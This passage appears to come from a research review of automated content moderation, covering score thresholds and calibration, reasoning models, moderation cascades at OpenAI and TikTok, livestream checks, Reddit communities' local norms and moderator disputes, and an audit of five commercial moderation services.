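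Platforms use thresholds for actions short of removal. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes a trial that began in November 2023 on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor. A classifier scored content for offensiveness, and the platform hid anything that scored 0.70 or above from the newsfeed. The livestreaming platform Twitch lets streamers vary the strength of AutoMod, a machine-learning filter for live chat, according to *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025). This filter is separate from Reddit's tool of the same name. In 2025, Meta raised its confidence thresholds for removing some content.

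A system with a removal threshold of 0.8 should be correct in more than 80% of its removals, provided the scores are accurate. Only the least certain posts it removes score 0.8, and most of the others score higher. Setting a threshold of 0.8 is therefore different from setting a target of 80% precision.

### When a score is not a probability

Setting a removal threshold by weighing the harm of wrongful removals against the harm of missed violations works only if the scores are well calibrated. In a well-calibrated system, about 80% of the posts that score 0.8 are violations, and the same match holds at every other score. Many language models are not well calibrated.

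In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a model scored 142,658 comments for toxicity without training on that task. Where it gave a score of 0.97, the average human rating was 0.49. A platform that removed everything above 0.8 would have deleted many comments on which people were about evenly split. The usual remedy is recalibration, which uses labelled posts to convert each raw score into the toxicity rate that human raters found at that score. Here it cut the average gap between scores and human ratings from 0.33 to 0.13 on natural traffic. This kind of recalibration can't reorder posts, so it doesn't help when a permitted post scores higher than a violation.

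The direction of the error also differs between models. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports average gaps of 0.127 to 0.368 between confidence and accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gap, flagged too much. Its gap was only 0.030 on harmful texts but 0.730 on harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B had the smallest overall gap but missed more harmful texts than any other model, so a platform that chose a model by calibration alone could pick the one that under-enforces most.

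Choosing a better threshold sometimes helps a lot. Jev is one of the new "System One" models, which accept instructions in ordinary language but return a probability or a choice without writing any reasoning. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), raising Jev's threshold from 0.5 to 0.85 improved F1 from 0.717 to 0.833 at detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules. Tuning the threshold made almost no difference for toxicity in the same dataset.

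A usable confidence score also lets a platform decide which cases to send to human reviewers. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested this on 3,689 Bluesky posts, giving Jev five similar, already labelled posts with each one. Jev was right 86.7% of the time overall. On the 71.9% of posts where its confidence was at least 0.8, it was right 94.3% of the time, which implies about 67% on the rest. Sending the remaining 28% to reviewers would be a sensible use of their time.

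The result depends on the model and the task. Laya, another System One model, was slightly less accurate on the posts it was confident about (63.4%) than overall (66.0%). When Jev had to identify which rule a Reddit comment had broken, if any, its confident answers were right only 67.6% of the time. About 30% of the Bluesky posts were unsafe, far more than on a typical platform, so 94.3% accuracy there doesn't mean that 94.3% of removals would be correct in live use.

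### Why reasoning pushes scores towards 0 and 1

Language models that reason before answering are often more accurate, but their scores are harder to use. The reasoning usually contains the conclusion before the model reaches the verdict word. If the reasoning about the manager post ends with "so the author is insulting the manager", the model will give "true" a probability close to 1. The score hardly reflects how likely the model was to reason its way to the opposite conclusion.

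*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tracked this process word by word. For one harmless message to a chatbot, the model's probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as its reasoning continued.

This matters most when a platform can tolerate few false positives. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned a model to detect unsafe messages. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 40.0% of unsafe messages without reasoning and 13.8% with it, even though reasoning improved overall accuracy. At the default threshold of 0.5, the reasoning version caught 76.9% of unsafe messages but flagged 15.3% of safe ones, which would mean about 153,000 wrongful flags on the million posts above. Combining the scores from both modes recovered much of the benefit of each.

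*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports that 99.8% of the scores from a reasoning model that checks chatbot conversations were at 0 or 1. Raising the threshold in such a system from 0.5 to 0.9 changes almost no decisions, because hardly any scores lie between those values.

An alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence, but the evidence is mixed. In *Safety-Flag*, stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 10 was better calibrated than word probabilities for every model. Chegini and colleagues found that stated confidence did much worse at low false positive rates, with a recall of zero on several datasets. Both findings can be true, because a ten-point scale can be well calibrated on average and still be too coarse for a platform that is willing to remove only one permitted post in 10,000.

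The chatbot studies are only indirect evidence about social media, but Liu and colleagues saw the same bunching in the models they trained on Meta's moderation tasks and tried two remedies.

One is to run the model several times, with some randomness in the reasoning, and average the scores:

P(violation given the post) ≈ average of P(violation given the post and one run's reasoning)

If four runs on the manager post gave scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.02, the average would be 0.74. That average reflects the model's uncertainty better than 0.99 does, because one of the four lines of reasoning led to the opposite verdict.

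On one task, averaging several runs raised recall at 90% precision by 0.03 to 0.05 over a single run without randomness, with no further gain after four runs. A single run with randomness was already 0.03 better, so averaging itself added at most 0.02, a small gain for roughly four times the computation.

The other remedy is to have the model reflect on its first verdict. After reasoning about the post and giving that verdict, the model answers a few narrower questions, such as whether the post contains a link, and then gives a final verdict. On one task, this raised recall at 90% precision from 0.05 to 0.59. A measure of performance across all thresholds rose much less, from 0.77 to 0.89, which suggests that the model could already distinguish many violations but its scores were nearly useless at strict thresholds.

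The improvement is large, and reflection adds only a few words to each answer. But Liu and colleagues report it for only one task, so it may be smaller on others. Precision at the same threshold would also be lower on a live platform where violations are rarer than in their test.

### Cascades, speed and cost

Reasoning is also slow. In Na's tests on a single graphics processor, the reasoning model took about 10 seconds per verdict, while a model of similar size that returned only a score took 68 milliseconds. Checking a million posts one after another would take about 2,800 hours with the reasoning model and 19 with the scoring model. Companies can shorten both times by processing many posts at once, but a large gap would remain.

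Most large systems therefore use a cascade, in which a model that needs little computing power screens everything and passes suspicious items to one that needs more. OpenAI does this with Safety Reasoner, its internal moderation model. Small classifiers select the content it examines, and they are tuned for high recall because anything they miss never reaches Safety Reasoner. Even with this screening, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's launches.

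A cascade changes both recall and precision. Suppose the million posts first go through a filter that passes on 98% of the violations and 2.5% of the permitted posts. The language model then receives 980 violations and about 25,000 permitted posts. If it catches 90% of those violations and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted posts, it makes 882 correct flags and about 250 wrong ones.

Recall for the whole chain is 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.88, lower than at either stage. Precision is about 78%, compared with 9% in the original example, because the filter discards most permitted posts before the model can wrongly flag them. In practice, precision would probably be lower, since permitted posts that get past the filter tend to resemble violations. Even a perfect language model would raise recall only to 0.98.

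*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage cascade at TikTok. A filter first compares each new video with a collection of known high-risk videos and screens out 97.5% of traffic. A language model that can process video then scores the rest. The cascade uses 1.5% of the computing power needed to run the language model on every video. In live experiments on 12 types of violation, it increased the number of automatic actions by 41% and improved precision by 19%.

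Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can cause missed violations. Their offline test can't show how many, because they drew its 50,000 videos from those the filter had sent on to the language model. The model's scores in that test therefore measure only the second stage of the system.

Cheaper models can also make it affordable to run a language model on everything. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model from ByteDance, TikTok's creator, that writes a short description of each video. A filter combines the description with other signals, applies a separate threshold for each policy, and sends risky videos to a smaller model for a decision. Describing a million videos costs about $180, compared with $3,444 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and $4,830 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, both 2025 models. At 100 million videos a day, the daily cost would be about $18,000 with ByteDance's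 model and at least $344,000 with either of the others.

Yang and colleagues also tested an extra step that looks up similar past violations. In a simulation, it raised recall on violations that tend to be missed from 51.1% to 53.6%, but lowered precision from 85.4% to 78.3%. Given the relative harm of missed violations and wrongful removals, that tradeoff could make sense for threats but would be a poor one for mild insults.

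Another way to save time is to publish first and check afterwards. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user continues, and intervenes if it finds a problem. On a social platform, the harm from this approach depends on how many people see a violation before the check finishes.

### Judging a livestream before it is over

In a livestream or live chat, the system has to act before it has the full context. A streamer might say "You're thick as a plank" and explain half a minute later that a manager said this to a customer. A system that judged only the first 20 seconds would find an insult, although the whole passage might be permitted. Waiting for the explanation would prevent this mistake but leave real insults on air for longer.

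Moon and colleagues found that context from the surrounding chat and video improved the detection of norm violations in livestream chat by up to 35% (summarised in *Understanding Fanchuan in Livestreaming Platforms*, 2025).

Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. A two-hour stream contains 360 clips of 20 seconds. If the system wrongly flags 0.1% of permitted clips and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁰, or about 30%. Real errors tend to cluster in the same streams, so fewer streams would be affected, but some would get many false alarms.

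Na measured a similar trade-off in chatbot answers, using a fast model that checked the text after every sentence. It stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they were finished, typically after 7% of the text, but also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers. The threshold favoured early interception. A stricter one would interrupt fewer harmless answers but let more harmful text through.

The most detailed account of a livestream system in use comes from TikTok. Yew, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Content Moderation in Livestreams*, divide each stream into 20-second clips and send the images, sound and text of each clip down two paths at the same time:

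- **Known types of violation:** A small classifier scores the clip, on average in about 0.4 seconds.
- **Similarity to past violations:** The system searches for matching clips from earlier violations, and a second small model compares the images and speech more closely. This takes about 4 seconds on average.

The similarity path checks whether several clips match the same earlier stream in the right order, which reduces false alarms from streams that merely share a background or screen layout.

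No large language model judges the live clips. Yew and colleagues fine-tuned one that handles images and sound, found it too expensive to run on live traffic, and used it to train the small models instead. The small models learn to reproduce its scores and some of its internal representations, a method called distillation. For the classifier, this recovered much of the lost accuracy:

| Model | Recall at 80% precision | Recall at 90% precision |
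|---|---|---|
| Large model, too costly for live use | 70.7% | 55.0% |
| Small model trained by the large one | 66.7% | 47.4% |
| Small model trained without it | 57.2% | 39.7% |

TikTok enforces automatically at the threshold where its classifier is 90% precise, so about one in ten automatic actions is wrong. At this threshold, the classifier alone catches fewer than half of violations. Human moderators check detections in a lower band, where precision is 70 to 85%, before TikTok acts on them.

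The similarity path's performance is less clear. The paper's abstract gives 76% recall at 80% precision, but its detailed results give 66% for the model that makes the close comparison. The path finds violations that the classifier misses, adding about 22% to coverage.

In a long-running experiment on the live platform, the classifier reduced views of unwanted livestreams by about 4%, and the similarity path reduced them by a further 2 to 4%. These reductions are much smaller than one might expect from the recall figures, probably because TikTok's other moderation was already stopping many of the same streams. The classifier also mainly targets unauthorised broadcasts of sports, films, television and music. A similar system would probably do worse at detecting harassment, because a single clip is often enough to recognise a football match, while harassment may depend on what the streamer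 said ten minutes earlier.

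## Why models misread the rules of particular communities

Reddit's communities are called subreddits, and their names start with "r/". Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 different rules from 5,225 subreddits for *Reddit Rules and Rulers*.

A model can misjudge a post under a community's rules for three reasons. A rule may use a word in a sense that only members know, moderators may enforce an unwritten norm, or moderators may disagree with each other, leaving no settled answer for the model to find. Clearer wording can fix the first problem, and a record of past decisions can reveal an unwritten norm, but neither helps much when moderators disagree.

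### Words with a local meaning

Members of r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A member who changes their mind awards a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them. One rule bans misusing deltas and telling others they should award one. The comment "Sounds like you owe him a delta" therefore breaks the rule, although an outsider would probably take it for a compliment. *SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) found that small models trained on the subreddit's past removals flagged comments of this kind that moderators had left up. These looked like mistakes, but the paper concluded that the models were right, because moderators had removed nearly identical comments before.

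Ordinary words can be local too. An insult about someone's looks violates civility rules in most subreddits but is the whole point of r/RoastMe.

Early language models applied rules like these poorly. In *LLM-Mod*, Kolla, Salunkhe and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the guidelines of several subreddits and 744 posts to judge. It passed 92.3% of the permitted posts but caught only 43.1% of the violations. It flagged a question about what Alexander the Great would have conquered next for breaking r/AskHistorians' ban on hypothetical questions. But it missed a post on r/changemyview that reported a friend's opinion about running, although the subreddit requires authors to argue for a view they hold themselves. These results are a rough guide at best, since the researchers or ChatGPT had written 108 of the 144 violating posts. Still, the low recall here and the high precision on balanced data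 in *Watch Your Language*, the 2023 study of the same model, are both consistent with GPT-3.5 flagging mostly obvious violations.

*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of how well models apply a community's own rules. It uses archived Reddit replies in which a moderator told a user which rule a comment had broken, with each reply matched to the text of the rule. The dataset contains 13,371 violations from 1,989 subreddits in nine languages, each paired with a comment from the same discussion that had drawn no moderator's reply. For each comment, a model receives the subreddit's description and all its rules, and has to pick the broken rule or answer "No rules broken".

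GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, chose correctly about 58% of the time at its high reasoning setting. Always answering "No rules broken" would score 50%. Adding the discussion, the original post, the participants and any images improved GPT-5.2's accuracy by only two or three percentage points over the comment alone. Accuracy also depended heavily on the kind of rule:

| Kind of rule | Accuracy |
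|---|---|
| Civility | 69% |
| Self-promotion | 63% |
| Evidence | 47% |
| Relevance | 44% |
| Low effort | 43% |

Most communities mean roughly the same thing by "be civil", but r/AskHistorians and a forum about a television show have very different standards for what counts as evidence.

Kachwala and colleagues' description of GPT-5.2 as only slightly better than a trivial baseline understates its performance. The baseline never finds a violation, whereas GPT-5.2, given only the comment, identified the exact rule broken, out of an average of about seven per subreddit, for 40.9% of violating comments, according to figures that Mazzoni and Failla reproduce. Some of its errors would also have been harmless. In r/santamonica, a user told another, "You must work for Dell," and went on to call Dell a "right wing a-hole". The moderator cited a rule against calling people paid shills, while GPT-5.2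 chose "Respect other redditors". A system built on it would still have removed the comment but given the wrong reason.

More seriously, GPT-5.2 flagged violations in about 31% of the comments labelled as permitted. Moderators had probably missed real violations in a few of these, but an error rate near that level is too high for automatic removal.

### Norms nobody wrote down

Moderators of r/Games often removed comments that criticised game companies, though no obvious rule covered them. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) found this in *Decoding the Rule Book* by training a separate classifier on each subreddit's removals from 2016 and 2017. They think the moderators felt that such complaints added nothing to the discussion.

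Their method produces a table of words and phrases that reflects the moderators' habits. During training, the program splits each comment into two pieces, scores each piece, and adds the scores to predict whether moderators removed the comment. Because the program learns to score fragments, the researchers can later give it a single phrase to estimate how strongly that phrase predicts removal in a particular subreddit.

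The same phrase can get very different scores in different subreddits. "Russian" scored 0.96 in r/politics, where users were accusing each other of being Russian spies, and 0.69 in r/history. "Trump" scored 1.00 in r/Games but 0.58 in r/politics. Place names such as "San Francisco" and "Utah" also scored unusually high in r/Games. Many subreddits ban off-topic comments, but the moderators of r/Games seem to have enforced that ban more strictly than most.

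Giving a language model the official rules did surprisingly little to close this gap. Kim and colleagues compared these approaches on 97 subreddits:

| System | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, told only that the text is from Reddit | 0.56 |
| ChatGPT, told the subreddit's name | 0.70 |
| ChatGPT, given the subreddit's rules | 0.68 |
| Small classifier trained on the subreddit's removals | 0.81 |

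Giving ChatGPT only a subreddit's name helped about as much as giving it the rules, presumably because it had learned a lot about well-known subreddits in training. Kim and colleagues add that about 70% of violations involve problems such as incivility, hate speech and spam, which the model already treats as unacceptable.

The rules did help in some subreddits, though the averages don't show it. In r/fantasyfootball, they raised ChatGPT's F1 from 0.32 to 0.48, still far below the trained classifier's 0.82. The classifier had learned that text containing phrases such as "should I use" is often removed, probably because the subreddit bans separate threads about a user's own team. The rule is public, but a newcomer might not realise how many innocent-looking questions it covers.

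Models also misread communities' norms about what they like. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) asked models to tell highly upvoted comments from ordinary ones, using 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits. They scored each system by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen highly upvoted comment above a randomly chosen ordinary one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

The best prompted language model, GPT-4o, scored 0.62 when given the community's description and the comment being replied to. Two much smaller language models scored 0.70 and 0.71 with the same context after training on the communities' votes. The best conventional classifier, trained separately for each subreddit, averaged 0.74. Asking models to reason step by step did not consistently help, and GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model in the test, did worst. A ranking that put the least toxic comments first scored 0.45,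 slightly worse than chance.

Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's errors. The model tended to favour long, earnest comments and to reject short jokes, casual swearing and, in gaming subreddits, references that only players would get. In r/AskHistorians, it approved of comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong.

With the simplest prompts, models rejected more than 80% of the comments that communities had upvoted most. That figure probably exaggerates how readily they reject popular comments. The models were asked whether a comment was in the top 5% by votes, but half the comments in the test were in that group. A model that took the question literally would answer no most of the time. This problem affects the AUROC results less, although for the prompted models they are also based on yes-or-no answers. Upvotes also depend on timing and visibility, and an unpopular comment usually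 breaks no rule. VASTU is therefore good evidence that models misjudge what particular communities like, but only indirect evidence about wrongful removals.

### Learning from a community's past decisions

One remedy for incomplete written rules is to train a model on moderators' past decisions. Zhan and colleagues trained small models for 15 large subreddits, using 8,000 past comments from each, half of which moderators had removed. Their best small model agreed with moderators on 77.9% of new comments. GPT-4o, which was given the rules and the preceding comment but wasn't trained on the subreddit, agreed 65.8% of the time. Showing the large models two or four random examples usually made little difference, though Command R+ mostly gained more than four percentage points.

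Zhan and colleagues found that the small models missed fewer violations than the large ones but wrongly flagged more comments. Comparing the top performer of each kind, they found that the small models' recall was 22 points higher and their precision 8 points lower. In r/changemyview, a small model flagged the comment "Very succinctly stated", a joke in reply to a post of more than 300 words, while all three large models did not flag it. Moderators who mainly want to avoid deleting good comments might reasonably prefer the large models, even though they are less accurate overall.

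New subreddits don't have thousands of past removals to learn from. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MoMoE*, tried to get around this by borrowing from established ones. They trained seven small models, each on a different subreddit. When a comment arrives from somewhere unfamiliar, their system works as follows:

1. It estimates which of the seven subreddits the comment most resembles.
2. The models for the closest subreddits each vote to keep or remove it.
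3. The system combines the votes, for example by simple majority.
4. GPT-4o turns the record of the votes into a short explanation and recommends human review if the models were divided.

On 30 subreddits that were not in the training data, the best version had an F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for one small model trained on all seven training subreddits together and 0.52 for GPT-4o. But norms learned from other subreddits don't fit everywhere, and the F1 of a slightly weaker version ranged from 0.45 in r/hillaryclinton to 0.78 in r/Overwatch, a gaming subreddit. Goyal and colleagues also built a version whose models specialised in kinds of violation, such as incivility or spam. Its best overall F1 was lower, at 0.67, but its results varied much less between subreddits.

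In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) trained small models to moderate by answering which rule a comment breaks. The training data came from Reddit and from Lemmy, a network of independently run forums. They report that the models also work on communities and rules absent from that data.

The large models in these comparisons are mostly old, and the training data for SLM-Mod and MoMoE comes from 2016 and 2017. A newer test suggests that a community's past moderation decisions still help. Mazzoni and Failla gave the System One model Jev the PluRule questions for six large subreddits. Jev gave the exact right answer 52.7% of the time with the rules alone, and 65.1% of the time when they added the five most similar past cases from the same subreddit. Nearly all of the gain came from violations, where Jev named the right rule 62.3% of the time, up from 37.1%. Adding the cases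 did not make it more likely to flag a permitted comment.

On PluRule's full test set, which includes many small subreddits with few earlier cases, the gain was smaller, from 48.4% to 53.6%. Laya, the other model tested, improved little on the full set and got slightly worse in the six large subreddits. Past decisions therefore help only if a community has enough of them and the model can use them.

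A model that learns from past decisions may also pick up habits that moderators would not defend. Kim and colleagues found that in 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the data that contained the word "mod". Many of those comments were presumably complaints about moderators. The researchers had balanced the data between removed and permitted comments, so the real shares were lower. They then had chatbots write 50 harmless comments containing "mod", and 16 of their 60 classifiers flagged all 50.

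More capable models have this problem too. In *Reading the Room*, Liu and Nalisnick (2026) put language models in a simulated debating community, where the models had to infer invented norms from other participants' behaviour. When those participants also had irrelevant quirks, the models copied the quirks along with the enforced rules, even when the researchers penalised unnecessary imitation.

### When a community's own moderators disagree

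Two moderators took opposite actions on a Reddit comment that read, "I had my doubts, but after the smoke cleared, it was a good experiment." The comment was ultimately removed. Nothing in the text shows what was wrong with it, and the moderators evidently disagreed about whether anything was.

The comment comes from *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of such disputes. Some subreddits publish logs of their moderators' actions. Alipour and colleagues collected five years of these logs from 24 subreddits and kept only the decisions to approve or remove something, about 4.3 million actions on 3.7 million comments. They excluded decisions made after the end of November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, because language models might have influenced them. They called a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, had taken opposite actions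 on it, and they treated the last action as the community's answer.

Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Disputed cases also more often involved hate speech, harassment or brigading, in which a group of users from one subreddit disrupts another. These judgments often depend on what the author intended. Rules about format and links caused little disagreement.

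In many disputes one side was a bot, so the disagreement didn't come from a hard judgment. The bots in these logs were older automation, mostly keyword filters. One removed a comment containing "entrenched" under a ban on transgender topics because it matched the letters "tren". A racism filter caught the joking term "europoor". When a bot acted first in a dispute, it removed the comment 95% of the time, and a human usually restored it. This is good evidence that keyword filters remove too much, but it doesn't show whether language models do.

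The size of the bots' share is less clear. Alipour and colleagues report that cases involving a bot made up 46% of the actions in disputes, but also that 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a human. It is hard to see how both figures can be right. The 13.5% figure probably overstates real disagreement, because moderators sometimes remove all the comments in a thread while they review it and restore them later. Almost 40% of the comments in the logs were there because of decisions about whole threads.

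Alipour and colleagues tested six language models on 1,000 of these cases from each subreddit. Half of the cases were disputed, and equal numbers ended in approval and removal. They gave each model the comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for removals and approvals. Deciding by coin toss would score 0.50 on an evenly split set.

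| Model | Undisputed human decisions | Human overruled a bot | Humans disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

On cases that divided human moderators, even the best models did about as well as random guessing. Llama 70B, the best model on undisputed human decisions, scored 0.61 on those but only 0.51 on the disputed ones.

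The 0.61 may be the more informative result, because the models did only a little better than chance on decisions that nobody contested. Disagreement between moderators can't explain that. Unwritten norms probably explain part of it, and missing context another part, since the models saw neither the thread nor the user's history. If a moderator removed a comment because the whole thread had deteriorated, no model could have worked that out from the comment and the rules.

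Some subreddits were also more predictable than others. In the disputed cases that Alipour and colleagues examined, Llama 70B had about a 46% chance of matching a given human moderator's action in a typical hard subreddit and a 60% chance in a typical easy one.

Alipour and colleagues go further and argue that better models may not solve the problem, because disputed cases are intrinsically hard. Their evidence is a measure of how much the text of a comment helps a model predict the final decision:

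information = log₂ P(decision given the text) − log₂ P(decision without the text)

If approvals and removals are equally common, a model that hasn't seen the text gives each a probability of 0.5. If reading the comment raises the probability of the correct decision to 0.8, the text has supplied about 0.68 bits of information. A negative value means the text misled the model. The comment about the smoke clearing scored −2.9, so after reading it the model gave the moderators' final decision a probability of about 7%.

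Cases that divided human moderators scored lower on this measure than undisputed human decisions across almost the whole range. But the measure depends on the model used, which here was RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that was given only the comment. The results show that these cases are hard for RoBERTa, but not what a much stronger model could do with the full thread and the subreddit's earlier decisions.

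The study has other limits. It could include only subreddits that chose to publish their logs, and most of those, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism, are about politics or other contentious subjects. Its even split of approvals and removals is also unlike ordinary moderation. None of the six models is among the strongest of late 2026. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini Flash are the smaller, cheaper members of their families, and the other four are open models with at most 70 billion parameters. A current top model might well do better on the undisputed cases. There is less room for improvement on the disputed ones, since a model can hardly be expected to predict which of two disagreeing moderators will act last.

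When two moderators disagree, experience seems to play some part in whose decision stands. In 11,587 pairs of contradictory human decisions, the moderator who reversed the other had served 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting novices. The difference is small for people who often moderate for years, so it could also mean that senior moderators make the final decision.

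### Whether a prompt can replace deliberation

Communities sometimes decide what their rules mean through disagreements between moderators. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) starts from this point and argues that policy-as-prompt can't govern a community even if the model becomes accurate.

Volunteer moderators apply a rule, run into cases it doesn't fit, argue about them, and revise the rule. If a model applies the rule instead, the volunteers see fewer cases and can gradually lose the knowledge they need to revise it well. Members may lose influence too, especially if moderators keep the prompt secret to stop people from getting around it. The model also follows its developer's instructions, which take priority over the community's.

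The other worry, which Palla and colleagues also raised about company policies, is that communities will rewrite their rules to suit the model. For instance, r/AskHistorians forbids speculative answers. If a model applied that rule poorly, the moderators might decide to require two cited sources instead. The new rule would be easier to apply, but it would remove a historian's careful answer that cites nothing and keep a wild theory with two links. The effect could be more personal in a volunteer community than at a company, since members use the rules partly to express what they want the community to be.

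Neumann and colleagues present an argument without an experiment, and part of it applies equally to the tools moderators already have. Reddit's volunteers have been turning their norms into lists of forbidden words for years, and "tren" is an example of what can result. Other members can at least read and dispute a rule written in plain English. Having to write down an unwritten norm could even be an improvement, since users of r/Games would presumably like to know if the community doesn't want complaints about game companies.

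Despite these worries, moderators' workload is a reason to use models. Kolla and colleagues counted 33 moderators for the 44.7 million members of r/AskReddit, who write thousands of posts a day. Alipour and colleagues cite an estimate that volunteers' work on Reddit is worth at least $3.4 million a year, and research linking that work to burnout. Moderators who spend time restoring comments that a keyword filter deleted have less time to discuss what the rules should be, so a model that handled routine cases well might lead to more of that discussion.

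Nobody seems to have measured whether it would. Goyal and colleagues say they did not study how MoMoE affects moderators' work, and Neumann and colleagues have no data on lost expertise. The accuracy figures give some reason to be cautious about the promised relief. Llama 70B's macro-F1 was 0.59 on cases where humans had overruled a bot, so moderators would still have had plenty to correct if that model had replaced the filter.

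The technical results may be the best argument for Neumann and colleagues' position. Jev improved most when it had access to a community's earlier decisions, and the small models in SLM-Mod learned local norms only from moderators' removals. People made those decisions. If a model takes over most of the moderation, people will make fewer new ones, and the system will increasingly rely on old decisions or on its own.

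How much a community loses by letting a model enforce a rule probably depends on the rule. Moderators rarely disagree about whether a title has the right tag, so letting a model check titles does little harm. They argue more about trolling and harassment, which are also the cases where models do worst. Alipour and colleagues suggest sending such cases to several moderators or to the most experienced ones. Moderators could also keep judging a random sample of the routine cases to stay in practice and provide fresh examples for the model.

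An arrangement like this may also suit volunteer moderators. *Altruism as Infrastructure* (2026), a study of a Facebook group for higher education in Bangladesh, describes earlier interviews with 26 people who moderate Facebook groups. When it came to automated tools, they cared most about keeping the final decision, and second about accuracy. Reddit's Rules Hub lets moderators keep that decision, but an exhausted team with thousands of posts a day will be tempted to choose automatic removal for every rule.

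## Why permitted speech gets removed

Platforms also remove permitted posts when the rules are clear. A rule may allow people to quote an insult in order to criticise it, but the system may still delete a post that does this. Some kinds of permitted speech are at particular risk of removal because they share words with violations or because judging them requires knowledge that isn't in the text.

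### Permitted posts that resemble violations

A football coach posts, "Someone shouted 'go home, grandad' at our goalkeeper on Saturday. Anyone who does that again is off the team." This is counterspeech, speech that answers or condemns abuse. A keyword filter that lists "go home, grandad" will flag it, and so will a classifier if most posts with that phrase in its training data were abusive. A language model can usually identify the post as counterspeech. It may still flag the post if the policy has no exception for quotations, or if the platform gives it only part of the post, such as a screenshot of the insult without the caption condemning it.

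Reclaimed words are insults that the people they were aimed at have adopted for themselves. "Calling all old biddies: book club is at mine on Thursday" is friendly if the author is an older woman herself and rude otherwise. A system that receives only the text can't determine which applies, but account details such as the author's biography and recent posts can help.

Models can also mistake friendly posts for hostile ones when they are written in dialect. In Ireland, "Our Aoife's band was deadly last night" is high praise, because "deadly" means excellent. If the people who label training data don't speak the dialect, they may mark such posts as hostile, and a model trained on their labels will learn to do the same. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found this pattern for African American English, whose typical features were more strongly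 associated with hate speech labels than those of white speakers' English.

Permitted posts are sometimes removed merely because they mention a minority group. A classifier may flag "My gay neighbours won first prize for their dahlias", which insults nobody, because it learned from datasets in which words like "gay" appear mostly in abuse. In one widely used dataset, Hartmann and colleagues found that annotators had labelled 85% of sentences containing neutral terms for minority groups as hate speech. A classifier trained on those sentences could label most of them correctly by treating any mention of such a group as hate speech.

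Satire is hard to moderate because its literal meaning is often false or hostile. "Good news: the council has fixed the potholes by reclassifying them as ponds" would break a rule against false claims about local government if the author expected readers to believe it. Meta argues that language models should handle satire better than conventional classifiers, according to The Decoder. This is plausible because their training data includes a lot of satire, but a policy that depends on the author's intent is still difficult to apply.

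### An audit of five moderation services

Hartmann and colleagues measured errors of this kind in five services that websites can use to check text: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's Moderation API, and Perspective, from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company. A website sends a text to the service, receives scores for categories such as hate speech, and decides what to do with them.

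Between March and August 2024, the team sent the services about five million queries. The texts came from four English datasets and concerned eight groups, including women and Black, Jewish, Muslim, disabled and LGBTQ people. About half were hateful. The table shows results for three of the datasets. The first number in each cell is the share of harmless texts the service flagged, and the second is the share of hateful texts it missed.

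| Service | Civil Comments (long, explicit) | HateXplain (short, explicit) | SBIC (implicit, with stereotypes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% |

Google's moderation service caught nearly all explicit hate but flagged more than half of the harmless texts in two of the datasets. OpenAI's service had the opposite problem on SBIC, where it missed hateful texts. Jigsaw's Perspective did well on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw also published, and much worse on the other datasets.

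Some of these errors come from badly chosen thresholds. On the fourth dataset, ToxiGen, which is largely machine-written implicit hate, Perspective flagged only 1% of the harmless texts but missed 75% of the hateful ones. Its scores ranked the texts fairly well (an AUROC of 0.83), so a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful texts. Hartmann and colleagues criticise every provider except Jigsaw for giving websites almost no guidance on thresholds.

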